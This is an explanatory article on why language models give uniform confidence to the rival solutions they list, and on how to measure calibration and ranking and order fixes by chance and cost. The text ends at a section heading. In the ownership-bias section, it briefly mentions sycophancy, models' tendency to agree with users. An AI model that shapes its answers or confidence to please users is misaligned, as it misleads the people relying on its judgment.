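# Confidence in alternative solutions proposed by language models: why it is so uniform and how to rank the candidates

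## What happens when a model proposes several solutions

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of writing. People use assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for problems with more than one possible solution, such as fixing a bug, diagnosing a set of symptoms or proving a theorem. The assistant often lists several candidates, and the user must decide which to try first.

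Suppose a web service starts to time out after an update. An engineer describes the symptoms to an assistant, which proposes three fixes. Fix A restores a database query that the update changed. Fix B raises the limit on how many database connections the service may hold open. Fix C restarts the service with a longer timeout. The assistant presents each fix in the same assured tone, as something that should resolve the problem, but only one is right, and the three differ greatly in how likely they are to work.

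| Fix | Chance that it is the right one | Time to try it |
|---|---|---|
| A: restore the changed query | 80% | 30 minutes |
| B: raise the connection limit | 15% | 20 minutes |
| C: restart with a longer timeout | 5% | 10 minutes |

The chances depend on what the engineer knows. Of a hundred incidents that look like this one, A would be right in 80, B in 15 and C in 5, although in any single incident A either works or does not. A's lead is realistic. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, recommends starting with recent changes, because a working system usually keeps working until something disturbs it. The guide also advises testing the most likely causes first, with some allowance for the risk of each test. An engineer who has only the model's equally confident tone to go by cannot follow that advice, and may well start with C because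 it is quickest, even though it is the least likely to work.

Tools built for root-cause analysis typically give a ranked list of suspected causes, each with its evidence, according to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models. A general assistant may also number its suggestions, but the numbers don't necessarily indicate a ranking. The even tone also appears outside invented examples. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave confidences for four answers, only one of which could be right, and these added up on average to well over 100%.

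### How a model writes a list

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how a model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. After the words "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of others. The software picks one token, usually by a draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, with higher temperatures giving the others more of a chance.

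The three fixes come out of this loop like any other text. The model writes A. It writes B with A already on the page, and C with both. If *c* stands for the question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ for the fixes in order, the probability of the list is

p(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ | *c*) = p(*y*₁ | *c*) × p(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × p(*y*₃ | *c*, *y*₁, *y*₂).

Each factor here is the probability of writing certain words after the preceding ones, not the probability that a fix works. The last factor may be high merely because few obvious fixes remain once the list has covered the query and the connections. The model can finish the list without estimating how likely any fix is to work, and the answer need not include a number unless the user asks for one.

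A model that writes token by token can still plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" ready as possible rhymes before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports similar planning in the larger of the Qwen-3 models it examined. So a model may already have planned fix C while it is still writing fix A, but that doesn't mean it has estimated how likely C is to work.

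Another way to get several candidates is to ask the model the same question several times, starting afresh each time. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) calls this parallel sampling and calls a list within one answer enumeration. It also describes a halfway form, iterative sampling, in which the model receives its earlier candidates and a request for one more. In parallel sampling each answer depends on the question alone, so the same fix can come up repeatedly, and the repetition carries information. If a model's separate attempts happened to follow the true chances, a hundred attempts would propose A about 80 times, B about 15 and C about 5, while the same model's list would name each fix once. Nothing guarantees that attempts follow the true chances, but even when they do, a list without repetition cannot show how the chances differ.

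A list is also only one of many that the same question could have produced. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent each of 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity fifty times from each of two countries, and compared which items came back and in what order. Both the items and their order can change from one run to the next, so the engineer should not read much into A's place at the top.

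A model's writing depends on its training, which has two main phases, pre-training and post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defines a base model as one that has been through only pre-training, in which it learns to predict how a document continues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that a base model continues text rather than answering. It might therefore follow the engineer's question with another question, as if both were posted on a forum. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes the goal of post-training as making the model follow instructions, which includes answering questions correctly. Developers train the model to imitate good answers and then reinforce answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This training also shapes how confident the model sounds.

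### Four things called confidence

Suppose the engineer now wants to know how confident the model is in fix A. Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least four quantities, which can have different values for the same fix.

The token probability, which comes directly from the loop, is the chance that the model produces these particular words, so it depends on phrasing as well as substance. "Restore the old query" and "undo the change to the query" describe the same fix, but the probability is split between them. A long answer also usually scores lower than a short one, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes measures that correct for length or group answers by meaning.

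Token probabilities can also be used to estimate whether a claim is correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, show the model an answer, ask whether it is right, and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) from the probabilities of the two possible replies. They call this "verbalized confidence", a term they also use for percentages that the model writes out, so the term can mean different things in different papers. Ordinary users usually see neither kind of token probability. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that outsiders can use many commercial models only through interfaces that hide the internal numbers.

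A stated number is a figure that the model writes in its answer, such as "80%". It is generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, and comes from the same loop as the description of the fix. The model could write "80%" while giving those characters a token probability of 30%, because the two figures measure different things. In practice, an answer may also lack a stated number that a program can read, which *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) separates from the number's accuracy.

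Most answers give no numerical confidence, so readers judge it from wording such as "this will fix it" or "you could also try". To compare such phrases, researchers must first convert them to numbers. Wang and Zhang list the usual methods: people assign a value to each expression, a program learns the mapping from a small set of examples, or another model reads the phrase in context and assigns a value. "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. A model's stated confidence includes both numbers and wording. In the timeout example, the engineer has only the wording, which is the same for all three fixes.

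Self-consistency, the agreement among repeated attempts, can be measured without asking the model to assess itself. One asks the model the same question, say, twenty times and counts how often it proposes each solution. If 14 attempts propose restoring the query (A), the agreement on A is 0.7. A person or program has to decide which differently worded answers propose the same fix, and twenty runs take more compute than one. Agreement measures stability, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues caution that a stable answer can be wrong.

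For fix A, the four signals might be a token probability of 0.02 for the exact sentence, a stated confidence of 90%, the words "this should resolve it", and an agreement of 0.7. The true chance that the fix works is 80%. Calibration is how closely such figures match real frequencies, which is separate from whether they rank A above B and C.

### Rivals, compatible candidates and missing answers

The right set of confidences depends on how the candidates relate to one another. A, B and C are rivals, meaning that at most one of them can be right, so their probabilities can total at most 100%. Here they total exactly 100%, because we assume that the right fix is on the list.

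In other lists, the candidates are compatible and several may work. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of list with one patient, who has a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. The clinician suspects either appendicitis or a kidney stone, so the diagnoses are rivals. To find out which it is, the clinician might order a blood count and a urine test, and both are sensible. A model could consistently give 90% confidence to each test, but not to each diagnosis. Puri and colleagues describe a training method that requires the confidences to total no more than 1 when a question has a single right answer, and drops this requirement when it may have several.

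Agreement between attempts is harder to interpret when candidates are compatible. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of twenty attempts, six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen. All eighteen are right, but the agreement on acetaminophen is only 0.3, as one would expect if the model were mostly guessing. The active ingredient in Tylenol, by contrast, has only one right answer, so eighteen correct attempts out of twenty give an agreement of 0.9. Low agreement is therefore evidence against a candidate when only one can be right, but may not be when the candidates are compatible.

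A list can also omit the right answer, whether its candidates are rivals or compatible. If an expired security certificate were causing the timeouts, A, B and C would all fail, however well they were ranked. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* uses lists of diagnoses that three older models, LLaMA 2, Bard and GPT-4, produced for 392 published cases, and some of these lists lacked the final diagnosis. Wang and Zhang describe one remedy, in which the model divides 100% among its candidates and an extra entry, "None of the above". An answer might give Paris 62%, London 18%, Berlin 5% and none of these 15%. Without the extra entry, the model would have to assign those 15 points to cities it had no reason to favour for the numbers to total 100%.

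Readers often cannot tell which sort of list they have been given, because an introduction like "Here are some things to try" fits all of them. Two entries may even be the same candidate in different words, such as raising the connection limit and enlarging the connection pool, so a list of four entries may contain only three distinct candidates.

### What it means for a candidate to work

A confidence of 80% in a fix is confidence that the fix will work, but "work" can mean several things. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if the program then behaves as intended under all the conditions it has to operate in. A good set of tests includes one that fails on the broken program and passes on the repaired one, and others that check that the repair has broken nothing else. But tests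 cover only some of the conditions, so a patch that passes them all can still be wrong in a case they miss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead judged patches by whether the people who maintain a project would accept them into their code.

A fix can also help a failing service without removing the cause of the failure. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of incident reports from large cloud systems, treats the root cause and the mitigation as separate prediction tasks. Google's guide tells engineers to get the service working as well as it can before they look for the cause. By that standard, fix C might deserve much more than 5%, because a longer timeout could let slow requests finish while the bad query stays in place. The 5% in the table assumes that a fix is right only if it removes the cause. The example also assumes a single cause,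 but according to Google's guide, real failures often have several, none of which would have done the damage alone.

A diagnosis can partly match what the patient turns out to have. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* therefore uses a graded scale. A list of diagnoses scores 5 if it contains the final diagnosis, 4 if it names the right condition but not the specific genetic subtype, 3 if it includes something closely related that might have helped, 2 if it includes something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing comes close. Calculating a success rate requires choosing the lowest score that counts as a success. Some medical data sets use a different standard. In the one that Puri and colleagues use, the target is a set of conditions that are plausible given the symptoms, so tuberculosis and pneumonia can both count as right for a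 patient who has only one of them. A model should be more confident that tuberculosis is a plausible diagnosis than that the patient has it.

In mathematics, the standard for judging a solution depends on whether the task requires an answer or a proof. Troshin and colleagues use school problems with a single correct number, which many derivations can reach, and they score the number. A faulty derivation can still produce the correct number. A proof is valid only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof in a formal language, can confirm this, though someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Two different proofs of one theorem may both be valid, but a proposed proof and a proposed counterexample to the same statement cannot both be correct.

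## Calibration, ranking, and what each is worth to the user

Suppose the engineer receives the same three fixes for each of 100 timeouts like the one above. Each incident has one right fix, so 100 of the 300 candidates are right. The model could give every fix 80% (a flat-80 report), much as the assured tone in the example implies. It could instead give every fix one third (a flat-33 report), or give the true chances of 80% for A, 15% for B and 5% for C (an informed report). Four measures help to judge these reports, and they assess different qualities.

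### Four measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with frequency. To compute it, one sorts the candidates into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of ten points each. In each bin one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of candidates that were right. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

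where *n*ᵢ is the number of candidates in bin *i* and *N* is the total. Zero is the best value. In the flat-80 report all 300 candidates fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.33, so the ECE is 0.47. The flat-33 report has no gap and an ECE of 0. The informed report also has an ECE of 0, because fixes at 80% work 80% of the time, and likewise for those at 15% and 5%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out this weakness: a model that always states its overall accuracy gets a perfect ECE while giving right and wrong answers the same score.

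The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and what happened:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*q*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)²,

where *q*ⱼ is the confidence in candidate *j*, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. In the flat-80 report a right fix adds 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64, and with two wrong fixes for every right one the average is 0.44. The flat-33 report scores 0.22 and the informed report 0.11. Even the informed report does not reach zero, since nothing in it reveals which incidents are the unusual ones where B or C is right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best score on average by stating the true probabilities.

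Models' stated confidence can be less accurate than giving every answer the same percentage. On the four-answer questions in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six chat models stated percentages with Brier scores from 0.25 to 0.70, where lower is better. Stating 25% for every answer would have scored 0.19.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Pick one right candidate and one wrong candidate at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for a tie:

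AUROC = P(*q*⁺ > *q*⁻) + ½ P(*q*⁺ = *q*⁻),

where *q*⁺ belongs to the right candidate and *q*⁻ to the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Both flat reports score 0.5, and the informed report scores 0.875. Only the order of the confidences matters here, so a model can have a good AUROC and bad calibration. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found this in a medical test, where a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331.

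The engineer, however, never has to choose between a fix for one incident and a fix for another. Ranking error therefore compares only candidates for the same problem. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, use it to study how well models rank their own solutions, and also split it into bias and variance. It is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the wrong candidate scores at least as high as the right one:

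ranking error = (number of pairs with *q*⁻ ≥ *q*⁺) / (number of right-wrong pairs).

The informed report orders both pairs correctly when A is right, one when B is right, and neither when C is right. Its average ranking error is 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × ½ + 0.05 × 1 = 0.125. Ties count as errors, so both flat reports have a ranking error of 1, the worst possible, although breaking the ties by coin toss would order half the pairs correctly on average. In papers where ties get half credit, the flat reports would have an error of 0.5.

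The table adds an inflated report, which gives A 95%, B 85% and C 75%.

| Report | Confidence in A, B, C | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-80 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flat-33 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Informed | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Inflated | 95%, 85%, 75% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The flat-33 report is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every fix the same confidence, so the engineer cannot use it to rank them. The inflated report ranks the fixes correctly despite having the worst ECE and Brier score in the table.

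Anyone with a record of past results can also correct the inflated report. If fixes given 95% confidence have worked 80% of the time, a new 95% can be read as 80%, and other confidence levels can be corrected the same way. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) did this for a model's stated confidence on factual questions and cut its ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. It used isotonic regression, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. The curve never reverses the order of two confidences, but it also cannot separate two candidates with the same number. Applied to the flat-80 report, this method would produce the flat-33 report. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to correct from outside than poor discrimination.

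### Scores pooled over many problems

Researchers often compute a single AUROC over all the answers in a test. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates such a pooled score into two parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between problems),

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. This share is usually tiny. The hundred timeouts contain 100 right and 200 wrong fixes, which make 20,000 pairs, and only 200 of those pairs (1%) belong to the same incident. Since the timeouts are all alike, the two parts happen to be equal. In a test that mixes easy and hard problems they can be far apart.

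*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one once. Every answer to the easy question has a confidence score of 1, and every answer to the hard one has a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because all answers to the same question have the same score.

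Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in five open models when they scored answers to mathematics and science questions by how certain the model was of each token, which is a different signal from stated confidence. One such score had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, with 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions but only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. About 99% of the pairs crossed questions, so the weak result for same-question pairs barely affected the pooled figure. Some of the gap came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. When they left these out, the gap shrank so much that it could have been chance, but the score still ranked answers to the same question poorly.

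Bulut used problem difficulty alone to predict whether an attempt by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would succeed. The predictor, which was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 attempts. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activations after its first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than chance, when attempts were compared only with others at the same problem.

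Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives 95% confidence to every answer on questions it gets right 95% of the time, and 5% to every answer on questions it gets right 5% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated but cannot choose between two answers to the same question. The paper also compares four ways of getting confidence from nine models, all now old. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.005 after rescaling, but ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. A method based on the token probability of the reply "1" had a higher ECE, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly. It also helped most when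 the answer was chosen by a confidence-weighted vote over repeated attempts. With this method, ten weighted attempts were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, compared with 11.1 for the plain 0 or 1.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can also reverse the ranking of two methods, so that the one that does better on each part of a test looks worse overall. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that models were more accurate on questions with more right answers, but most measures of their confidence were lower. A pooled score then compares low-confidence answers to easy questions with high-confidence answers to hard ones, so it may understate how well confidence ranks the answers to each question.

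There is good evidence that stated confidence reflects something about the particular attempt as well as the question's difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared attempts only between questions with the same difficulty score, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. But those attempts answered different questions, and separating them may be easier than separating three rival fixes for one timeout.

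### Confidence in the whole list

Before choosing an order, the engineer may want to know whether the list contains a working fix at all. Puri and colleagues call the answer set-level confidence and compute it in two ways. When only one candidate can be right, the confidences add up:

*q*(list) = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ.

If a model gave A 70%, B 12% and C 4%, the list would have a confidence of 86%, and the remaining 14% would cover causes that the model had not listed. When several candidates may be right, the list fails only if all of them fail. If their chances are independent,

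*q*(list) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₖ).

The confidence that a list contains a right answer depends on the formula used to combine the confidences of its candidates. One of the models that Puri and colleagues trained gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If exactly one diagnosis could be right, these would add up to 100%, and the list would be certain to contain it. In their data several diagnoses can count as right, so the confidence is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 71%. This formula assumes that the diagnoses are independent, which is a strong assumption. Two fixes with a 50% chance each have a 75% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together.

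Puri and colleagues check these figures with a set-level ECE, which compares the confidence in each list with how often such lists contain a correct answer. A low value would help the engineer decide whether to start on the list or look for other causes, but not which fix to try first.

### What a ranking is worth

The best order depends on cost as well as probability. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that candidate *k* is the right one, and *c*ₖ the time it takes to try. Suppose *k* and *j* are neighbours somewhere in the order, and *R* is the chance that everything before them has failed. If *k* goes first, the expected time spent on the two is

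*R c*ₖ + (*R* − *p*ₖ) *c*ⱼ,

because the engineer reaches *j* only if *k* fails as well. If *j* goes first, it is

*R c*ⱼ + (*R* − *p*ⱼ) *c*ₖ.

The swap changes nothing for the candidates before or after the pair. Subtracting one line from the other leaves *p*ₖ *c*ⱼ > *p*ⱼ *c*ₖ as the condition for trying *k* first, which is the same as

*p*ₖ / *c*ₖ > *p*ⱼ / *c*ⱼ.

The comparison doesn't depend on *R*, so it works for any two neighbours in the list. Swapping neighbours until no swap saves time sorts the candidates by probability divided by the time each takes to test.

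In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Lín (2013) traces the rule to work by Smith in 1956 and Bellman in 1957. Breese and Heckerman (2013) used it to plan repairs of faulty devices in an earlier paper with the same title, which dates from 1996. Their example is a computer that will not print.

In the timeout example, A offers 0.80/30 = 0.027 per minute, B 0.15/20 = 0.0075 and C 0.05/10 = 0.005. The order is therefore A, B, C, and the expected time is

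30 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 34.5 minutes.

An engineer who believes that the three fixes are equally likely should start with the cheapest, because only the times differ. That gives the order C, B, A, with an expected time of

10 + 0.95 × 20 + 0.80 × 30 = 53 minutes.

This is the worst of the six possible orders. A random order would take about 44 minutes on average. The engineer has reasoned correctly from the confidences given, but loses 18.5 minutes per incident because they are equal. The loss is the same whether they are all 80% or all 33%, so the perfect calibration of the flat-33 report saves no time.

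An engineer who follows the order in the inflated report tries A first and needs 34.5 minutes. One who divides each reported confidence by the time that candidate takes gets 0.032 for A, 0.043 for B and 0.075 for C, so tries them in the order C, B, A and again needs 53 minutes. C takes a third as long as A, so it should go before A only if it is more than a third as likely to work. Its true chance is one sixteenth of A's, but the inflated report puts it at almost four fifths of A's. When candidates take very different amounts of time to try, the confidences must be roughly proportional to the true chances, not just correctly ranked.

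When every test takes the same effort, only the order of the candidates matters. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a program that generates many candidates, scores them with little effort and then runs a more demanding check on the most promising ones. They assume only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Their method gradually increases how many candidates it generates and checks. Under this assumption, it keeps the expected total effort within a constant factor of the lowest achievable by someone who knew the true chances of passing.

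Calibration matters when the user can commit to a candidate without testing it. In one problem from Ding and colleagues, a prize worth 1 is in one of several boxes, and each check multiplies the prize's value by a factor γ below 1. The best policy is to commit to a box without checking if its probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most probable box. With γ = 0.9, this means checking a box at 80% but committing to one at 95%. Someone who mistakes 80% for 95% will skip a worthwhile check, even if they rank the boxes perfectly.

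*Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) turns the probability-over-cost rule into a score for judging models. The score measures the extra cost of trying wrong candidates before the right one, averaged over random testing costs, and like the Brier score it is proper. The paper compares it with log loss, a common score that depends only on the probability given to the right answer and ignores the order of the others. In a simulation with nearly 600 image classifiers for skin lesions, both scores ranked the models much as their diagnostic costs did, with correlations of 0.86 for the new score and 0.84 for log loss. The new score had a large advantage only when the confidences in the wrong diagnoses were randomly sharpened or flattened, which lowered its correlation to 0.75 and that of log loss to 0.19.

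### When the simple order fails

The derivation assumes that trying a fix shows for certain whether it works, but tests of real code are less reliable. It also assumes that a failed fix does no damage and that the effort each fix takes doesn't depend on which fixes were tried before it.

The candidates must also be either rivals or independent. If they are rivals, A's failure raises B's chance from 15% to 75% and C's from 5% to 25%. Both rise by the same factor, so B stays ahead of C and the engineer can keep to the original plan. If the candidates are independent, one failure doesn't change the other candidates' chances, and the same swap argument leads to the same rule.

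The plan can go wrong when candidates share a cause. Suppose the list also contains fix D, which adds an index to speed up the changed query, and D would work in 70 of the 80 incidents where A works and in no others. If A fails, the query is not the cause and D cannot work, even though its overall 70% chance makes it look like a strong second choice. The engineer should therefore revise the chances after each failure and then try the remaining fix with the highest ratio. Lín notes that, for a single fault, this method never takes more than four times the effort of the best possible order. He also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that many seemingly hard problems have fast solutions. With only three or four fixes, the engineer can compare all the orders.

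The rule also fails when candidates share preparation. If B and C both need the same maintenance window, trying one shortens the time needed for the other, so their times are no longer fixed. Lín also considers questions, which are checks that repair nothing but narrow down the cause. Suppose checking the query log would show for certain whether the changed query is the cause. The engineer would then skip A whenever it could not work, and the expected repair time would fall from 34.5 to 28.5 minutes. The check is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes.

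### Limits of the measures

ECE depends on how the confidences are binned. Suppose fixes given 81% confidence work 89% of the time, and an equal number given 89% confidence work 81% of the time. If one bin covers 80% to 90%, its average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero even though both confidences are wrong and rank the two groups in the wrong order. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that bins can conceal opposite errors in this way.

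Language models make the problem worse because they give a few round numbers so often. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's confidences clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that changing from 10 bins to 20 changed the model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, often gave probabilities exactly on the boundary between two bins, so the score depended on which bin included the boundary.

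Small samples push ECE upwards. If ten fixes each have an 80% chance of working and a stated confidence of 80%, the confidences are correct, but seven or nine fixes may work by luck instead of eight, and the ECE averages about 0.10. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the usual calculation counts such noise as error, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins for the size of the sample. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing subsets from one data set. The ECE averaged 0.263 (standard deviation 0.038) with 50 cases and 0.240 (standard deviation 0.008) with 500. A difference of a few hundredths between two models on a small test may therefore be due to chance.

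Estimating AUROC requires enough wrong answers as well as right ones, and strong models may make too few errors. The rheumatology test could not estimate it for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one set of questions because they made fewer than five errors. A value above 0.5 can also depend on very few answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, but only the 3–13% of answers below the top confidence produced any separation. A user would have seen the same confidence on all the other answers, whether they were right or wrong.

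All four measures also require someone to mark each candidate right or wrong. Puri and colleagues marked diagnoses by exact string match, which would reject "acute appendicitis" if the reference said "appendicitis". Suppose a strict grader rejects one in ten correct answers because of their wording. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence would then appear to be right only 85.5% of the time and overconfident by almost ten points. Partly right answers cause a similar problem. If getting the service to respond again is enough for fix C to count as right, the informed report's 5% may be far too low.

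## When the confidences of rival candidates do not add up

All the measures above need someone to mark each candidate right or wrong. One kind of error can be found without marking. If only one candidate can be right, their confidences should not total more than 100%. If a model gives three such rival fixes 80% each, at least one of those figures is too high, whichever fix works.

### What coherence requires

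A set of confidences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, including the rule that confidences in rival candidates can total at most 100%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) justifies this limit with a betting argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If a ticket pays $1 when a certain fix is the right one, anyone who takes 80% at face value should consider 80 cents a fair price for it. Tickets for all three fixes then cost $2.40, but at most one pays, so the buyer loses at least $1.40.

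The total is meaningful only if each candidate counts once. Suppose the model gives A 80%, C 5%, "raise the connection limit" 15% and "enlarge the connection pool" another 15%. The total is 115%, but the confidences are still coherent because the last two entries are the same fix. Matta and colleagues therefore group answers that mean the same, average the confidences within each group and add up the averages, which gives 100% here. If the two wordings had received 15% and 40%, the confidences would be incoherent in another way, because one fix cannot have two different chances of working.

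The confidences of compatible candidates can add up to more than 100% without contradiction, but they can still be incoherent in other ways. Fix D, the extra index from the previous section, works only in incidents where A also works, so D never deserves more confidence than A. Confidences of 85% for D and 80% for A are therefore incoherent, although each figure looks reasonable by itself.

The confidences in an incomplete list of rivals may total far less than 100%, as when a model gives A 20%, B 10% and C 10%. Scaling these figures up to 50%, 25% and 25% would remove the warning that all three candidates are probably wrong.

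Coherent confidences can be badly wrong, as when a model gives 80% to a wrong answer and 5% to the right one. Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if two attempts at the same question produce different answers, their confidences total 120%.

Matta and colleagues measured how far a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model strays from these rules. The model answered each of 1,500 short factual questions 16 times and stated its confidence in each answer. After they merged answers with the same meaning, the total confidence per question differed from 100% by an average of 506 percentage points. A total can fall short by at most 100 points, so the large differences must be totals above 100%, where the model was nearly certain of several different answers to one question.

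The same model seemed coherent on other tests, but only because nearly all its stated confidences were close to 1. When a question has two steps, the confidence in the final answer should equal the confidence in the first step multiplied by the confidence in the second, given the first. Stated confidence differed from this product by only 0.06 on average, since 1 × 1 = 1. Agreement between repeated attempts, which varied much more, differed from it by 0.26. The whole question also cannot be easier than its second step alone, yet agreement was higher for the whole question in 31% of cases, compared with 4.9% for stated confidence. A model that is almost certain of everything can therefore pass several coherence tests, even though its confidences in rival answers add up to more than 1.

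### Whose answer is it?

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They took four-option multiple-choice questions and placed each option, one at a time, in either the model's turn of a chat or the user's. They then measured the model's confidence in that answer as the token probability of "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

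The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference averaged 16 points for token probabilities, 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. It varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model but only 1.5 for the larger Llama. Depending on the way of asking, the confidences in the four options totalled between 198% and 315% on average for answers in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

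These totals prove overconfidence even without the answer key. Exactly one of the four options is right, so confidence should average 25% per option. It averages about 50% when the total is 198% and about 79% when the total is 315%. The ECE must therefore be at least about 25 points in the first case and 54 in the second.

The researchers call the effect an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. That inference would be fair if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers had planted all four, and at least three were wrong. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. The bias also appeared in school mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions and in factual questions without options. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed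 it too, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three ways of asking.

The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as if it came from the user. The engineer could paste one fix at a time into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to work, without mentioning where it came from. In the experiments this lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how the model was asked, but the totals stayed well above 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute more of the miscalibration to post-training than to the chat format. They also didn't measure discrimination. Lowering every confidence by a similar amount would improve an overconfident model's ECE without helping the engineer choose between A, B and C.

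### Dividing by the total

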